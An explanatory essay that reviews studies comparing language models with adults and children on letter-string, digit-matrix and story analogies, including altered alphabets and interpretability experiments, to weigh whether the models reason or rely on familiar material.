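Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 was almost perfect at naming the next letter, but Webb and colleagues found that it was right only 10.8 percent of the time about the distance between two letters. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, which may partly explain the gap. They also differed in what they asked, since Lewis and Mitchell named the relation and asked for the letter, while Webb and colleagues gave two letters and asked for the relation. To solve an analogy, GPT-4 must first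 work out how the source changed and then make the same change to the target. It may have been good at the second step and bad at the first.

On that reading, each side has evidence about a different half of the task, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the first half. Webb and colleagues treat measuring the distance between two letters as counting, which supplies the input to analogical reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell consider recognizing that one letter is the successor of another a basic part of making the analogy.

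### A test of the parts

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave the same models short analogies and a separate test of the counting those analogies require. The analogies used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. In the counting test, they showed each model the list and asked which item came one or two places before or after a given one.

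Claude 3.5, a model from Anthropic, found neighbouring characters about equally well in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and the list of symbols, but its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68 percent with the Latin alphabet to 46 percent with symbols. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, could find neighbouring letters in both the Latin and Greek alphabets, but its accuracy on the analogies fell from 85 percent with Latin to 63 percent with Greek. Trouble finding neighbouring characters can't account for these drops. The results for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, fit the counting explanation better, since it did badly on both tasks with symbols and well on both with the Latin and Greek alphabets.

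All the models were worse at finding an item two places away than one place away. Hodel and West's puzzles relied on an interval of two, so some of the failures they found probably came from this difficulty. But Stevenson and colleagues also tried very short analogies that tested one rule at a time, such as c becoming d. With symbols, the models had trouble when the rule was "previous", although they had little difficulty finding previous items when asked directly. They seemed able to follow the order but not to use it in the analogy. There were only five questions for each rule, and nobody compared answers puzzle by puzzle.

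A model may also have learned what comes next in each familiar list without having a general concept of "next". Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for such general concepts in the internal activity of two Llama 3.1 models. For "antonym", the activity was similar whether the question was in English or French, and fairly similar when it was multiple choice. For "next" and "previous", they found no such stable pattern, and the activity depended on whether the model was continuing a known list, such as the weekdays, or picking out a word or letter beside a marker. The lack of a general concept would explain why skill with the ordinary alphabet transfers poorly, even if the model had not memorised particular puzzles. The finding is only suggestive for GPT-4, which may work differently from Llama, and a general concept could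 also exist in a form their method does not detect.

### Turning a strange problem into a familiar one

In the journal version, Webb and colleagues also consider the objection that GPT-4 converted the letters into positions and may have solved the resulting number puzzle because such puzzles are common in its training data. They reply that people also solve hard problems by representing them in a new way, as psychologists have long described, and that they do this whenever they use an analogy. GPT-4 received only the unfamiliar puzzle and found the familiar version without help.

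This is a good answer to the charge that GPT-4 could only repeat puzzles it had seen. But the conversion may not have taken much insight, since looking up an item's position in a list is routine in programming.

The answer is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If converting the letters is part of reasoning by analogy, then GPT-4's failure to do it without code was partly a failure of analogy. If it is only an auxiliary task, doing it well is not evidence of analogical reasoning. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) takes the first view and lists re-representation among the abilities that GPT models' failures on new alphabets call into question.

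Webb and colleagues could answer that thinking to convert the letters to positions is the analogical part, and that carrying it out is just counting. GPT-4 might have had the idea and only been unable to carry it out. The step-by-step answers it gave without code should show whether it tried to work out positions and got them wrong.

### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

Lewis and Mitchell's position does not explain the size of the improvement. A model with no ability to find and transfer relations should not go from solving about one puzzle in five to matching Webb's participants just because it can run code. The counting explanation does not account for the fix problems, or for why models that can name the next letter have failed at an interval of one.

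A better test would ask the same model three questions about each puzzle, in separate conversations: how many places the letter moved in the source, which letter is that many places from the one to be changed in the target, and what the answer to the whole puzzle is. If counting is the only obstacle, the model should solve nearly every puzzle for which it gets the first two questions right. If it often fails those puzzles, the problem is in choosing the relation or applying it to the target.

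Researchers could also remove the counting without bringing in numbers. For puzzles with an interval of one, they could print the neighbours next to the puzzle: after k comes w, after w comes b, and so on. Code execution helps with counting but also turns the puzzle into a familiar kind, so researchers can't tell from its success which kind of help mattered. A list of neighbours would leave the order as strange as before. If accuracy rose to its level on the ordinary alphabet, that would strongly support Webb and colleagues' view that the models could handle the analogy once they had the positions.

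Research on models' internal workings offers another way to separate finding a rule from producing the right letter. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which Webb co-wrote, describes three stages in how language models continue abstract patterns. Early components turn the items into variables, middle ones identify the pattern among the variables, and late ones retrieve the item that fits.

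Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, then interfered with these stages in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. The model had to complete three-word patterns in which the last word repeats the first. Without examples, it followed this rule 1 percent of the time. When Wessel inserted a signal that carried the rule, accuracy rose to 86 percent. When Wessel also switched off the late retrieval components, accuracy reached only 13 percent, because the model had the rule but usually could not produce the word. The same experiment on letter strings in a permuted alphabet could show whether a model answers wrongly because it fails to find the relation or because it finds the relation but fails to look up the letter.

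## Memory or reasoning: what later tests show

If GPT-3 succeeded because the puzzles were familiar, as Hodel and West believe, then language models should do worse whenever researchers make the material less familiar but keep the reasoning the same. Several groups have since tested this with other models and puzzles. Some of these researchers were already involved in the dispute. Mitchell co-wrote the largest set of altered tests and a comparison with children, and Webb co-wrote two studies of what happens inside models.

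### Moving a few letters at a time

Hodel and West shuffled the whole alphabet, whereas Lewis and Mitchell moved only 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. They made seven alphabets for each of these numbers and wrote 420 simple puzzles for them, and another 420 in the ordinary alphabet. In one alphabet, b and u trade places. A puzzle in it shows a u c d becoming a u c e, so i j k l should become i j k m. They also wrote 40 puzzles in alphabets made of symbols. All these puzzles had an interval size of one, so a larger interval can't explain the failures.

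People's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to the next. The GPT models' accuracy fell when letters moved, and fell sharply again with symbols. In the extended study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 263 people took part, and some puzzles had one to three generalizations. These are the average scores across all the alphabets:

| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
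|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.488 | 0.350 | 0.452 |
| One | 0.358 | 0.333 | 0.175 | 0.271 |
| Two | 0.317 | 0.194 | 0.131 | 0.219 |
| Three | 0.260 | 0.160 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

People led GPT-4 by 30 points on the simplest puzzles. The gap on altered alphabets alone is probably wider, because the averages include the ordinary alphabet. Symbol puzzles, on which the models did worst, also made up 14 percent of the people's answers but only 2 percent of the models'.

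The gap between people and the models narrows on harder puzzles because people fail them too. GPT-3 scores almost as well as people on puzzles with one generalization, but the people's average includes symbol versions, which lowered it, and GPT-3 was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell could have tested it on those. When people solve about a third of the puzzles or fewer, a small gap is weak evidence that a model reasons as well as they do.

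A solver who ignored the new alphabet would still get the a u c d puzzle right, but would fail more often as more letters moved. The models might therefore struggle with permuted alphabets because the ordinary order interferes. Symbols have no ordinary order, yet the models did worst on them, so interference can't be the whole explanation. However, there were few of the simplest symbol puzzles, and all were successor or predecessor problems, in which the solver has to find a new symbol.

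Lewis and Mitchell found no clear gap between people and the models on one type of puzzle, extending the sequence. This type is the closest to what a language model is trained to do, continue a text. The models also applied rules that did not fit the example, such as answering i j k l m when only the last letter should change. These mistakes made up more than 30 percent of the errors sampled from GPT-3 and GPT-4, compared with about 15 percent for people.

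GPT-3's original lead over people on letter strings has not held up well either. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the UCLA students on the simplest puzzles, and they generally outscored the GPT models even in the ordinary alphabet. Mixtral-8x7B also did not surpass people when de Varda and colleagues repeated the original letter-string test. They did not make the letter strings or matrices less familiar, so their replication can't show whether Mixtral relied on familiar material. Mixtral came out in December 2023, after the UCLA study, so the matrices may not have been new to it.

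### How new were the Digit Matrices?

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the Digit Matrices, Webb and colleagues' best evidence against memorisation, by moving the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell or by replacing the digits with symbols. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 301 people.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.715 | 0.771 | 0.704 |
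| GPT-3.5 | 0.813 | 0.480 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.477 | 0.792 |

The symbol results favour Webb. Both models still did better than people, so they were not relying on facts about particular digits. But Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the puzzles in which digits rise or fall in steps, because the symbols had no order. The remaining puzzles depend on which items match or recur. The results therefore don't show how well the models would do on puzzles with digits in a new order, the equivalent of a permuted alphabet.

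Moving the blank cut GPT-4's accuracy by 33 percentage points, while people did slightly better. In a matrix with rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 6, the pattern is equally clear whichever cell is missing. A model can fill in the last cell by continuing the text, but the answer for an earlier cell belongs in the middle of what the model has already read. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it probably understood the layout.

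These results make the novelty of the matrices weaker evidence of reasoning. The puzzles may well have been new to GPT-3, but finishing a regular sequence at its end was a very familiar kind of task. Memory of particular puzzles does not explain the original scores, yet a model with a general grasp of the relations should not have depended so heavily on where the gap was. Webb could reply that filling a gap in the middle is another auxiliary task demand, and Lewis and Mitchell's experiment does not rule that out.

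GPT-4 showed a different weakness on the stories. It chose the better analogy in all 18 problems when that analogy came first, but in only 13 when it came second, whereas people scored 78 percent in either order. Familiarity with the stories can't explain the gap, because the stories were the same in both orders.

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often matched the original story sentence by sentence. In one problem, a mule can't reach some pears that look rotten, and in the matching story a girl can't afford some records that look bad. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this similarity, GPT-4's score fell from 31 to 26 out of 36, and people's fell from 78 to 70 percent. The drop for people is more certain than GPT-4's because it is based on 720 answers in each condition.

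### Children and an invented alphabet

Stevenson and colleagues gave their short puzzles to four language models, 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. Each person solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then matching ones in Greek and in symbols.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
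| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The children did worse than GPT-4o on the Latin puzzles, but changing the alphabet did not significantly affect their performance. A solver can therefore carry the rules over to a new alphabet without finding the puzzles easy. The models also had some advantages, since they received a worked example that the people did not and could see their earlier answers to the matching puzzles.

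The Greek results are the most informative about familiarity. The children did not know the Greek alphabet, but the models could recite it, and the researchers gave them the names of the letters ("alpha", "beta") instead of the characters. All four models still did significantly worse than with the Latin alphabet, so knowing the order of the letters was evidently not enough. Puzzles using the Greek alphabet are probably rarer in the training data, as Hodel and West's explanation requires, but longer names may also be harder for a model to handle than single letters.

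The models also made different errors from people. If a b becomes a c c, then g h should become g i i, but the models sometimes copied the new letters literally and answered g c c. Stevenson and colleagues found that such answers made up 5 to 21 percent of each model's responses and almost none of the people's. Larger models generally did better, especially with symbols, so the weakness was not a fixed feature of language models.

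### Evidence from inside models

Test scores alone can't show how a model reached its answers, so some researchers have looked at models' internal activity. Opiełka and colleagues found no general concept of "next" or "previous" in two Llama 3.1 models. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, could still name the neighbouring item in familiar lists, such as the weekdays, 98 percent of the time.

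They then gave this model letter-string puzzles that used only the relation "next", each with a worked example.

| Letters moved | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Each task produced its own distinct pattern of activity in the model. If the model had represented all ordered lists in a similar way, its activity should have changed gradually as more letters moved. The distinct patterns are the best internal evidence for a version of Hodel and West's view, in which success depends on a familiar list and not on memory of particular puzzles. However, the test used about 20 puzzles per alphabet, and the model solved only about a third of those in the ordinary alphabet, so it is a poor stand-in for GPT-3.

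Yang and colleagues have the best internal evidence for reasoning over memory. They gave Llama 3 70B three-word patterns in which the last word repeats either the first or the second, as in "lamp river lamp". After two examples, the model completed a new pattern correctly 95 percent of the time. The researchers chose the words at random, so the model could not have memorised the sequences.

To find out how the model did this, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word played different roles. Copying the activity of certain components from one prompt into the other shifted the model's answer towards the other rule. Switching off enough of these components reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The model was therefore using a representation of each word's role, although this representation also kept some information about the word itself.

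This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only recall. But the task only requires noticing which words match, and the answer is always in the prompt. Language models handle letter-string puzzles of that kind well even in strange alphabets. Stevenson and colleagues found that the models did well on rules about repeating a letter, even in Greek or with symbols, but had difficulty with rules about order.

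Wessel looked for the same mechanism in letter-string puzzles that do depend on order. In Gemma 2-2B, the middle and late components that mattered most for the word patterns also mattered most for the letter strings, though the early ones differed. This counts against the idea that the model solves letter strings from a separate store of remembered puzzles. But Wessel used only the ordinary alphabet, so the model could have recalled the next letter from memory, and it always had worked examples to follow.

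With two examples, Gemma solved 89 percent of the successor puzzles but only 17.6 percent of the predecessor puzzles. In the predecessor puzzles, it always gave the correct last letter, which stays the same, but it gave the correct replacement for the letter that changes only 23.6 percent of the time. Ten examples raised its overall predecessor score to 76.4 percent. Both kinds of puzzle require counting a single step, so distance can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that models learn to predict what comes next, and the alphabet usually appears in forward order in text. Relying on that order is also a kind of familiarity, but a much broader kind than having seen the puzzles before.

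### How training can produce both shortcuts and rules

Researchers can't rerun GPT-3's training with different data, but they can with small networks. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on patterns like Yang's, using arbitrary tokens in place of words. In some versions, each token played only one role during training, so a network could recognise the pattern from the identity of the third token without comparing it with the others.

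All these networks scored almost perfectly on new problems that resembled their training, so those problems could not show which networks had learned a rule and which had learned a shortcut. Li and Webb then reversed the roles of the tokens. Networks that had trained on only 100 tokens with fixed roles now failed, whereas those trained on many more tokens still succeeded.

This supports Hodel and West's method, since only an altered test revealed which networks had learned the rule. It also weakens their conclusion. Networks trained on more varied data were more likely to develop an abstract mechanism, so tracing an ability to the training data does not show that it is mere recall. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* reports a similar dependence on data, as well as on training choices and model size. However, these tasks were artificial, so the results can't show which kind of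 solution GPT-3 had learned.

### Between recall and a general procedure

A model that only recalled puzzles should fail almost completely with an invented alphabet, while one with a fully general procedure should do about as well as before. Most of the models fell between the two. GPT-4o, for example, solved the easiest of Stevenson and colleagues' puzzles 92 percent of the time across the three alphabets. Even if it made no mistakes in Latin or Greek, it must have solved about three quarters of the symbol versions, and it can't have remembered those answers because the researchers had invented the symbol list.

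An average score can also combine success on some rules with failure on others. The models could repeat a character in any alphabet and could often find the next one, but they had much more trouble finding the previous one or the one two places ahead. A model would produce this pattern if it handled sameness generally but its knowledge of order was tied to particular lists. Neither "memory" nor "reasoning" describes such a model well.

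People also do better with familiar content. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people's accuracy fell substantially on symbol puzzles with one generalization. Yang and colleagues note that psychologists have long documented similar effects in human reasoning, and suggest that the brain's abstract representations may be imperfect too. A drop on unfamiliar material therefore doesn't prove that a solver can't reason. But the models' scores dropped even on the simplest symbol puzzles, where people's held steady.

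### Newer models

The studies that compared models with people on altered alphabets gave the models little or no room to reason before answering. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and left models trained to reason step by step for future work. These results cover models released between 2022 and 2024, and they are no reason to expect a current reasoning model to fail on a permuted alphabet.
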